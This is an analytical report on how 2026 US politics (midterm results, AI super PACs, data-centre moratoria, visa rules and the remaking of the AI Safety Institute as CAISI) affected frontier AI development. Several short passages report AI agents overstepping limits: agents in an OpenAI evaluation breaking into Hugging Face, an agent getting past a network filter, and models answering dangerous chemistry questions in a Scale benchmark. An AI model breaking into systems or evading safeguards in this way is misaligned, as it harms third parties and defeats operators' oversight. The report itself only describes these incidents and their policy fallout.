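A better test would compare people who are alike in other ways but differ on data centres. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an attempt at this, using an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among opponents of data centres, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25 percent for the Republican. Opponents were more likely to support Democrats even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. This is the best evidence that the issue helped Democrats, but it is a correlation. Trump promoted data centres loudly, so a voter who had turned against him over prices or the war in Iran might have turned against data centres as well.

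### Defeated boosters

Newsweek's scorecard is weak evidence that voters punished support for AI. By the morning after the election, 15 House Republicans had lost their seats, and Newsweek classed the records of 13 of them as favourable to AI. But Republicans in Congress are generally more favourable to data centres than Democrats, so an election that goes badly for Republicans will remove many supporters of AI whatever voters think of it. If about 85 percent of Republicans in competitive seats had such records, we would expect about 13 of the 15 losers to have them even if AI had no effect on the vote. A better test would compare Republicans with different records in similar seats, which Newsweek's count doesn't do. The Senate figures are even weaker evidence. Newsweek says that two of five defeated Republicans, "or 60 percent", were boosters, but two of five is 40 percent.

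The results for two governors also suggest that party mattered more than a candidate's position on data centres. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, both became more sceptical of them before the election, according to Mills, but Abbott lost and Shapiro won. However, Abbott's change may have come too late to convince voters, since his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called his pause on permits a pause "in name only".

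AI probably added to a Democratic victory that would have happened without it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. In mid-October, 36 percent of voters approved of Trump's performance and 69 percent disapproved of his handling of the cost of living, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. Voters who thought the economy was bad supported Democrats, and CBS News (2026) describes the election as a referendum on Trump.

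South Carolina is one of the likelier exceptions. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, whose advertisements called Graham "Data Center Darline". But Andrews also presented Graham as Trump's puppet, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two messages.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In September, Hawley opened a Senate investigation into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* lists AI-enabled hacks among the reasons public concern grew during the year.

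The breach drew more attention to AI safety, but anger at AI predated it. In May, two months before the breach, Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed a local data centre. The breach also did not make AI a top priority for voters. About eight weeks after it, only 11 voters in the Times/Siena poll named AI as theirs. Demands for stricter oversight after the breach are weak evidence of populism, since any party might have made them.

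### The AI super PACs

AI money funded two opposing networks of super PACs that fought over who should write the rules for AI. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wants a single light set of federal rules in place of state laws. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) and Koltai's *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026) report that it received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, for a total of $125 million.

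Public First, founded by two former members of Congress, one Democrat and one Republican, wants stricter AI rules. Its non-profit arm had raised $80 million by the end of September, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). This restriction may matter less than it seems, because money for other work can free up other donations for campaigning. The non-profit does not have to name its donors, so outsiders can't easily check whether this happens.

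Each network has one affiliate for Democrats and another for Republicans. Leading the Future paid for an advertisement that praised a Utah Democrat for fighting "MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's affiliates did much the same. Koltai studied more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often did not mention AI. Both networks probably thought that Trump would sway more voters than AI would. Leading the Future had the less popular position on AI, but that can't explain why Public First often avoided the subject too.

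Published spending totals differ widely, mostly because they cover different races and dates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives a figure for Leading the Future's spending in primaries, and the newsletter HR NEWS (2026) repeats Sledge's figures for the general election.

| Source | Races and dates | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles Times | Congressional races up to 21 June, both networks | Over $37 million |
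| Sledge | 2026 primaries, both networks | $50.7 million |
| UA.News | 2026 primaries, Leading the Future only | $27.4 million |
| HR NEWS | General election up to 26 October | Leading the Future $7.4 million, Public First $1.1 million |
| NDTV Profit | Midterms as a whole, counted after the election | Leading the Future at least $54 million, Public First over $63 million |

Part of the gap comes from state races. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida. Public First's own total of $63 million is harder to reconcile. Subtracting Leading the Future's $27.4 million from Sledge's figure for both networks leaves about $23 million for Public First in the primaries. The $63 million may include transfers to other committees or advertising that didn't ask for votes. Transfers can also lead to double counting. Leading the Future had paid out about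 $52 million by early November, but $40 million of it went to its own two affiliates, which then spent it on races.

Guardrails Alliance, one of the smaller groups and a critic of AI companies, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost. Together, the AI groups spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the midterms, or the cryptocurrency industry, which spent $166 million.

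### The Bores primary

The most expensive contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in Manhattan on 23 June. One candidate, state assembly member Alex Bores, had written New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier model safety, and Leading the Future made him its first target. HR NEWS reports that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against him and Public First spent about $13.2 million for him, though NDTV Profit puts Public First's spending at $15 million. With 85 percent of the vote counted, Micah Lasher led Bores by 39.1 percent to 35 percent.

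Leading the Future could claim a victory, but its spending may not have decided the race. Bores had more AI money behind him than against him. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. A super PAC backed by Bloomberg spent $10 million on Lasher. Leading the Future attacked Bores for lobbying reasons, but the attacks may have helped him, because they gave him good material for a populist campaign against "some of the most powerful people on the planet".

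The network changed its behaviour afterwards. Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was. Leading the Future says it favours primaries because money has more effect there, where few voters know the candidates. Any lobby could reasonably adopt that strategy, so the retreat alone doesn't prove that public anger caused it.

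Win counts don't show which network had more influence. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Some winners also disagree with the people who paid for their advertisements. Donalds came out in favour of state AI rules, and Ben McAdams, the Utah Democrat whom Leading the Future had praised for fighting MAGA, called for "federal guardrails".

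## How politics speeds or slows development

Elections change the pace of frontier AI only if they change something developers need. To build a better model, a company needs sites with enough electricity for its chips, money, and skilled people. Since 2025, American politicians have intervened in all three, sometimes in opposite directions.

### Federal permits and local bans

In July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14318, which tells federal agencies to speed up environmental reviews and permits for large data centres. It covers projects that cost more than $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts of new electricity supply, according to CoinGape's *Goldman Sachs Warns Democratic Wins Could Threaten 45% of US Data Center*. Boston 25 News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* reports that his administration is also trying to connect data centres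 to power plants and to convert Cold War uranium plants into data centre sites.

Populism explains little of this. Ruddock (2025) notes in *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* that Trump built on an effort the Biden administration began in its final days, and rivalry with China would push most presidents the same way.

But federal agencies control only some of the permits. Governors appoint the regulators who oversee electricity prices and grid connections, and local authorities keep important planning powers, as The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) explains. Ruddock reports that by December 2025, towns or counties in at least fourteen states had imposed moratoriums. On 14 July 2026, New York became the first state to halt construction of large data centres, for up to a year, according to S&P Global.

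Ballotpedia, a website that tracks US elections, counted 40 wins for tighter limits on data centres in 41 local votes on 3 November. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gives the same figures. The consulting firm Redbud found 47 referendums, with restrictions winning in 44 of the 45 that had complete results, according to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. For the whole of 2026, Ballotpedia's figure is 46 wins in 47 decided measures, according to Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026). Early articles gave lower numbers because counting had not finished. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026), for example, reported at least 33 wins for opponents. In all of these counts, the industry lost almost everywhere.

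The measures themselves block very little planned capacity. Many apply only to data centres above 25 megawatts or for a limited period such as 180 days, and state law often protects projects that already have approval. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers* puts the capacity directly affected at 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts or more, roughly half a percent of what developers plan nationally. The votes may have a larger effect by frightening officials. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67 percent of voters backed an amendment aimed at a Meta campus, and voters also recalled the mayor and two other commissioners.

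Polarisation doesn't explain these results well. *Election Aftershocks* (Nieboer, 2026) found that median support for limits was about 77 percent in both the counties Trump had won and those Kamala Harris had won. Before the backlash grew, Republican legislatures did enact almost all the 2025 laws to attract data centres, but concern about power prices was bipartisan, as the Center on Global Energy Policy's *data centers and their energy use trends in state capitals* found. By the autumn of 2026, candidates of both parties were competing to sound tougher on data centres. David Crowley, a Democrat who won the governorship of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent attacked him for that position.

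### The Texas pause

Texas matters most because it has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called it "the epicenter of AI development", but in August 2026 he froze new grid connections for data centres, and in September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for them.

Abbott had a practical reason for the pause. Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts to the Texas grid, more than five times its record demand, according to *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026). Many of these requests were speculative. The chair of the state's utility commission said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here", and the pause gave the grid operator time for an audit. A governor with no populist leanings could have done the same for these reasons.

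His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause "nothing more than an election year stunt". She promised to stop all approvals until the legislature acted, so that communities would no longer be "powerless against these global corporations", as The Business Times' *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval after US election rout* reports. That language is closer to populism, though criticising corporations is not the same as claiming to be the only true voice of Texans.

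Abbott lost, and in mid-November the regulator began issuing permits again, weeks before the audit was due. Within days it had approved 2.9 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres, including one for Elon Musk's SpaceX, according to Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*. The grid operator's separate hold on large new connections stayed in place. Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027. She will need a deal with a Republican state Senate to pass the protections that would end her own pause.

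The pause could delay Anthropic but barely affect OpenAI, for reasons unrelated to either company's politics. The difference is when their campuses get permits. A campus for Anthropic south of Dallas will generate all its own electricity from gas. Anthropic signed up for 1.6 gigawatts, but the campus's developer has a permit for only about 490 megawatts, and Cleanview sees no way for it to get the second permit before Abbott leaves office. A campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County also has less than half the power it needs, but its second permit will probably come in time.

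A national moratorium is much less likely. When Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for one in March, Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders, AOC Introduce Bill to Pause Data Center Growth* (2026) judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber. Townhall's *Republican Senator Josh Hawley Has Called for a Nationwide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) shows that Hawley's call on 11 November was one line in a social media post that also called for defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. In May he was asking only for protection against higher electricity bills, according to Lightman's *Data center battles started in the states. Now it’s at Congress*. His change of position widens the coalition for a moratorium, but Trump can veto any bill that reaches him.

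### What losing 45 percent would mean

After the midterms, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 percent of planned US data-centre expansion, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*.

Suppose US capacity was due to double in a year, from 1 unit to 2. If 45 percent of the planned addition is missing, capacity reaches 1.55 units instead of 2.

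We can express the shortfall as a delay by finding when the original plan would have reached 1.55 units. If planned capacity grows at a steady rate and doubles every 12 months, it reaches 2^(t/12) units after t months. This equals 1.55 when t = 12 × log₂(1.55), or about 7.6 months. After a full year, the country is therefore about 4.4 months behind the plan.

If the restrictions end after a year and capacity goes back to doubling annually, the country stays 4.4 months behind. If capacity instead keeps growing by only 55 percent a year, it takes 19 months to double, and the delay gets longer every year.

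The doubling assumption matters less. In October, before the election, Goldman forecast that US capacity would grow from 64 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to 90 a year later, according to CNA's *Goldman sees US data center growth intact despite opposition*. Removing 45 percent of that smaller addition gives a delay of about 4.9 months.

Both figures are closer to an upper bound than to a forecast, mainly because Goldman's 45 percent measures where projects are. It is the share of planned capacity in states where Democrats are likely to add restrictions, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Democrats Spent Year Demanding Data Center Moratoriums. They Own The Narrative* (2026). Goldman did not predict that all of it would disappear. Most of the other published figures have the same limitation, but Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) also estimates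 the delay.

| Source | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Rystad Energy | Capacity announced for 2027–2030 in states that will have Democratic governors | 77% |
| Goldman Sachs, in Freedom Bunker | Planned capacity in states where Democrats are likely to add restrictions | 45% |
| Cleanview | Planned capacity in nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause | 41% |
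| The National | Planned capacity in five states where Democrats took the governorship from Republicans | 37% |
| Rystad Energy | Capacity that a new Texas pause, lasting until September 2027, would delay | About 3 GW |

Three gigawatts is small compared with the 121 gigawatts that Rystad expects developers to add nationally between 2027 and 2030. If the pauses lasted another year, capacity at the end of 2029 would be about 170 gigawatts instead of 177. At the average pace Rystad expects, developers would need less than three months to build the missing 7 gigawatts.

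The estimate is low because a pause on permits mostly affects projects that don't have them yet. Of the capacity Rystad expects, only 16 percent still needs approval, and about half of the capacity planned for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that the research firm Modo Energy counts about 25 gigawatts under construction in Texas and 90 that have got no further than an announcement or a grid study.

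Some of the capacity would have been late anyway. The American Public Power Association reports that Goldman expected only about 60 percent of the capacity scheduled for the next year to arrive on time, falling to roughly 50 percent over two years. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) described power as a constraint in February 2026, before New York or Texas had paused anything. Counting a project that lacks a transformer as lost to politics would exaggerate the effect of politics.

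Restrictions also lapse, and developers can go elsewhere. Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research thought Texas projects with neither power nor permits would "probably go to Louisiana, Oklahoma or nowhere". Candidates who wanted a moratorium lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, so developers still have places to move to. But moving delays them, because they have to find land and power again.

Finally, companies can protect frontier training by giving it a larger share of their computing. Suppose a company planned to use 40 percent of its 2 units, or 0.8, for research and training. If it has only 1.55 units, it can still use 0.8 for that work by raising the share to 52 percent, which leaves 0.75 units for customers instead of the planned 1.2. The company gives up revenue, so it probably can't do this for long, but late data centres needn't delay the next model by the same number of months.

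Rystad Energy may be too optimistic. In its main Texas scenario, it assumes that regulators will need only about two months to approve projects once the pause is lifted. If they needed six to eight months, the delayed capacity would rise from 3 gigawatts to about 7. One company could also face a large delay even if the national average is small. Cleanview reports that all of OpenAI's planned sites are in states whose new governors backed a pause during the campaign. But a delay at OpenAI would slow frontier development only if its rivals were slow to take its place.

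### Political conflict and investment

Uncertainty can cost developers money even on a site that nobody has banned. Nieboer estimates that a site with its chips installed but no power costs between $8.4 million and $14.7 million a year per megawatt. Waiting before construction costs under $1 million. A developer that doubts it will get a permit therefore has good reason to delay construction.

The economist Marina Azzimonti studied this effect across the American economy in *Partisan Conflict and Private Investment* (2018). She built a monthly index of how often newspapers reported policy disagreements among federal politicians, and compared it with investment both across the economy and at individual firms. Investment was lower when the index was higher. She estimated that rising conflict accounted for about a quarter of the fall in corporate investment between 2007 and 2009.

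Those years also included a financial crisis, which gave politicians more to fight about and companies less money to invest. Azzimonti used statistical controls to separate the effects of political conflict from those of the crisis, but controls can't rule out every common cause. Her index also covers federal politicians, while most of the limits on data centres come from states and towns, where the parties often agree. AI developers may also be less willing to wait than ordinary firms, because a company that waits may lose its lead. In 2026 five technology companies expected to invest more than $700 billion in US data centres, despite a bitter election year, but we can't know whether they would have invested even more in a calmer one.

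Research on populist leaders also points to slower growth, over a much longer period. In *Populist Leaders and the Economy* (2023), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch identified 51 populist presidents and prime ministers who governed between 1900 and 2020. They compared each country with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other countries whose economies had followed a similar path before the populist took office. After fifteen years, a country's GDP per person was about 10 percent lower than in its synthetic control, a loss of around 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

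This is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but populists often win because an economy is already in trouble, and a synthetic control may not capture all of that trouble. The evidence is also of doubtful relevance to AI. Funke and colleagues link the losses to trade barriers, unstable public finances and weaker institutions, which can take many years to harm an economy, but frontier developers release new models every few months. A president can also harm the economy as a whole while helping an industry he favours, as Trump does with AI.

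Share prices after the midterms are more direct evidence, though they are hard to interpret. The day after the vote, the cloud companies CoreWeave and IREN fell by 9.9 and 11.2 percent, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all rose, according to The Daily Upside's *The Lone Star State of Data Centers After Historic Texas Midterms*. Investors may have expected restrictions to hurt companies that depend on new sites and to make existing sites more valuable. But the election can't explain the whole decline, because Goldman's index of AI shares had already dropped 15 percent in October. Borrowing costs were rising, and The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* also mentions the espionage scandal at Nvidia.

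The most lasting effect on investment may come from rules about who pays for the grid. From January 2027, Virginia will require large customers to sign 14-year contracts and post up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. Rystad Energy expects such terms to matter more than moratoria, especially for speculative projects. These rules have support in both parties, and a regulator who wanted only to protect households from a bad debt would write much the same ones.

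### Visas and research money

The third input is people. In September 2025 Trump issued a proclamation requiring employers to pay $100,000 with each new petition to bring in a worker from outside the United States on an H-1B, the main temporary visa for graduates in specialised jobs. In December the Department of Homeland Security changed the H-1B lottery to give applicants at the highest of four wage levels four entries each, and those at the lowest level a single entry.

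A leading AI company can afford the fee, and its high salaries give its applicants the best odds in the new lottery. Universities and small start-ups are worse off because they pay less and often hire people earlier in their careers. The rules may therefore concentrate AI talent in the richest companies before they reduce the country's overall supply.

The number of new international students at American universities fell by 17 percent in autumn 2025, according to a survey by the Institute of International Education. The figure covers all subjects, and the drop came after the government stopped scheduling student visa interviews for several weeks that spring. Established AI researchers have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), followed 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who had worked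 at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. But these researchers had arrived long before the new rules, which mainly affect people who have yet to come.

Companies can also hire abroad. Britta Glennon found in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2024) that multinationals short of H-1B visas expanded their foreign offices, particularly in China, India and Canada. If AI developers do the same, some research will move abroad without slowing much.

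Federal research funding changed less than the president wanted. For 2026 the administration asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic computer science, from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, though it listed AI among its priorities. Congress approved about $8.75 billion. The administration did more damage by suspending individual grants. In summer 2025 it suspended hundreds of grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, including funding for the mathematician Terence Tao. A judge then ordered the foundation to restore the grants it had suspended. Singling out one university fits populist hostility to academic elites better than the budget request does, because someone who only wanted to cut spending would have little reason to do it.

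These figures don't measure whether frontier research slowed, or by how much. Private companies pay for the training of frontier models, so cuts to public research would affect them mainly by reducing the supply of new scientists, an effect that would take years to appear.

### Pauses that politicians did not order

The clearest interruptions to frontier development in 2026 came from the developers themselves. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September, after an agent got past a network filter, OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models, and Reuters reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1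 Astra. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

Safety incidents explain these pauses better than politics does. No official ordered them, and OpenAI's first pause came before Hawley opened his Senate investigation. Fear of regulators may have made both companies more careful, but a company that had just lost control of its agents had reason to stop anyway. If there is a gap in model releases in autumn 2026, these pauses may therefore explain it, rather than the midterms.

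So far there is no measured slowdown to attribute to politics. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the top score rose from 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) to 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), or about 16 points a year. That is slightly faster than Epoch's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024.

The restrictions are also too recent to show up in such a measure. A data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so a project that Texas stopped in September 2026 would not have trained a model before late 2027. The same delay makes it hard to credit Trump's permit order with the record capacity that came online in 2025, because developers had started most of those sites before he signed it.

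## Agencies and rules that change with each administration

When Congress hasn't passed a law on AI, federal rules usually rest on executive orders, which a president can issue or revoke alone in a day. Data centres take a year or more to build, so the rules can change before one is finished. When a rule is revoked, the officials who ran it lose their authority, and some may leave. Companies that spent money to comply may expect a later president's similar rule to lapse too, and put less effort into it.

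Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025. The testing body that grew out of the order survived the change of party, but its most disruptive year came later in Trump's presidency, after he had already remade it.

### Biden's order and its replacement

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and the results of its own safety tests. Companies did not have to pass a test or get permission to release a model. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not finalised it when Biden left office.

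The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and undo whatever conflicted with a policy of American dominance in AI. The new order added no reporting duty, so frontier developers no longer had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs.

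Ordinary deregulation explains much of the repeal of the AI reporting requirement. Business groups had objected to using the Defense Production Act to demand these reports, and most Republican presidents would probably have dropped the requirement. Polarisation better explains how Trump did it. He revoked Biden's entire executive order on AI before anyone had worked out which parts were worth keeping, and his party's platform had attacked the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas".

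Trump later accepted some government testing. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that asks companies to submit advanced models up to 30 days before they release them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The order shows that he didn't oppose every federal role in frontier AI, but it doesn't show that he had rejected the earlier order only because Biden wrote it. This is because the new scheme is voluntary, while Biden's reporting duty was mandatory, and because Anthropic had since built Mythos, a model that can carry out cyberattacks.

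### From safety institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute stayed open after Trump revoked Biden's order. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2024) describes the institute as a product of that order. But the institute was part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency, and had funding from Congress. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute's guidelines were already voluntary.

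The AI Safety Institute's role changed less than its new name suggested. FedScoop, a trade news site for federal technology officials, judged in *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* that the body's primary role was "more or less the same". It would still test models, write voluntary guidance and act as the industry's main contact in government.

Its mandate did become narrower, though. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the unit's official page, lists "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as the focus of its tests. The page also gives it the job of resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is trade diplomacy rather than testing. (The longer name dates from autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence"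 instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

| | AI Safety Institute, January 2025 | CAISI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report large training runs | Yes, under Biden's order | No |
| Annual appropriation | $10 million | $10 million |
| Companies with testing agreements | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Models in its published tests | American, tested jointly with the UK | Mainly Chinese, with American models for comparison |
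| Head | Permanent director | Acting director |

Testing grew the most. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced the three new agreements and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would hide. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. The administration would have had no reason to sign them if it had only wanted to get rid of Biden's institute.

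### Money and staff

CAISI's appropriation was the same in fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The change of party therefore doesn't explain its small budget, which Congress held flat under both presidents while the number of models to test grew.

*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that is spread over two years. It says the UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the British budget at about eight times CAISI's. The two ratios are compatible, since a British budget of a little over $80 million would be about eight times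 CAISI's appropriation alone and between five and six times its total with the loan.

The best published figure for staffing comes from Transformer, which reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people as CAISI. But it also reports that many people regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. He joined the institute under Biden, stayed through the change of president, and was still its head of AI safety in mid-2026.

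### Upheaval under one president

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, but the White House removed him four days later. His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. By November CAISI still had no permanent director.

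Burns's removal is the best evidence in CAISI's history for Weyland's prediction that populist leaders prefer loyalists to experts. According to the Washington Post, as cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed Burns once it realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic. Some officials thought the reason was the administration's feud with the company. A conventional deregulator would have had little to gain from the removal, since OpenAI and other developers wanted a capable CAISI.

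But a conflict of interest is a plausible alternative explanation, since any president might hesitate to let someone who had just left one AI company test its competitors' models. Christiano kept his job despite having worked at OpenAI, which suggests that the White House objected to Anthropic in particular. However, he had left OpenAI years earlier and was not the director, so his conflict of interest was smaller. Fall was also a scientist who had run a large research agency, not an unqualified party loyalist.

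The web page about the new testing agreements disappeared within a week of their announcement, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished the June executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

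After Trump signed that order, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put the order into effect. CAISI kept testing internally. The same article describes a struggle for control in which Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security officials to have more say, while David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, warned that too much testing by anyone would slow the release of models.

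National security is a more convincing explanation for the halt than lobbying. Whatever their party, officials who had just seen what Mythos could do had reason to worry about publishing details of dangerous abilities. Rivalry between offices probably mattered too, since some officials complained that the order had created a new group to do CAISI's existing work. Lobbying doesn't explain the halt well, because OpenAI was asking the administration to preserve CAISI's power.

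In mid-2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested one of them only days earlier, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on that model's abilities. But Transformer concludes that the test results had little effect on the decision, and that it came out of a contest between advisers and business leaders with access to the president.

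In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would soften findings to please the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. Both could happen, because a president interested in test results can fund the unit generously and still decide which results to make public.

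### What CAISI still publishes

The Associated Press also reported that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research", which is too broad, because two of its assessments came out after the halt. On 17 July, a few weeks after the halt, NIST published *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which CAISI had finished 22 days after the model came out. It found that this Chinese model had cyber abilities similar to those of a leading American model released four months before it. NIST followed six days later with *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covered another Chinese model and was produced with the British institute.

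The second assessment shows that the unit could still do demanding technical work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two of its tests. In the first, the testers gave models 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser and measured how far each got towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 got through 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts.

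Both assessments cover Chinese models, a pattern that predates the June halt. For the Biden years, NIST's list of the unit's work includes joint tests with the UK of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. For the Trump years, it includes two evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Rivalry with China is the obvious explanation. The shift leaves Americans with more to read about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of the models most of them use.

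In the autumn, CAISI published general guidance rather than assessments of particular models. In October it issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents where an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or evaluation. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that CAISI wrote them with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. After that summer's breach at Hugging Face, almost any government would have wanted something similar. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps people do things they couldn't do without it.

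Some projects from before the renaming also survived. In February 2025 the institute agreed to work with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models. The first product, described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, appeared 20 months later. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous.

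The rules for pre-release testing are much harder to examine. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to hand over key documents on its voluntary framework, despite having reached an agreement in a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether CAISI's tests have any effect, or what would make a company fail one.

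### Why experts stay or leave

*Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a formal model of why government officials become experts. An official in the model decides whether to put effort into learning about a policy area. The knowledge is useful only in that job, so the effort is worthwhile only if she expects to stay and expects politicians to let her use what she has learned. Officials who care about policy, the "zealots", will make the effort if they have both job security and influence over policy. The "slackers", who don't care about policy, never make it, however secure their jobs are.

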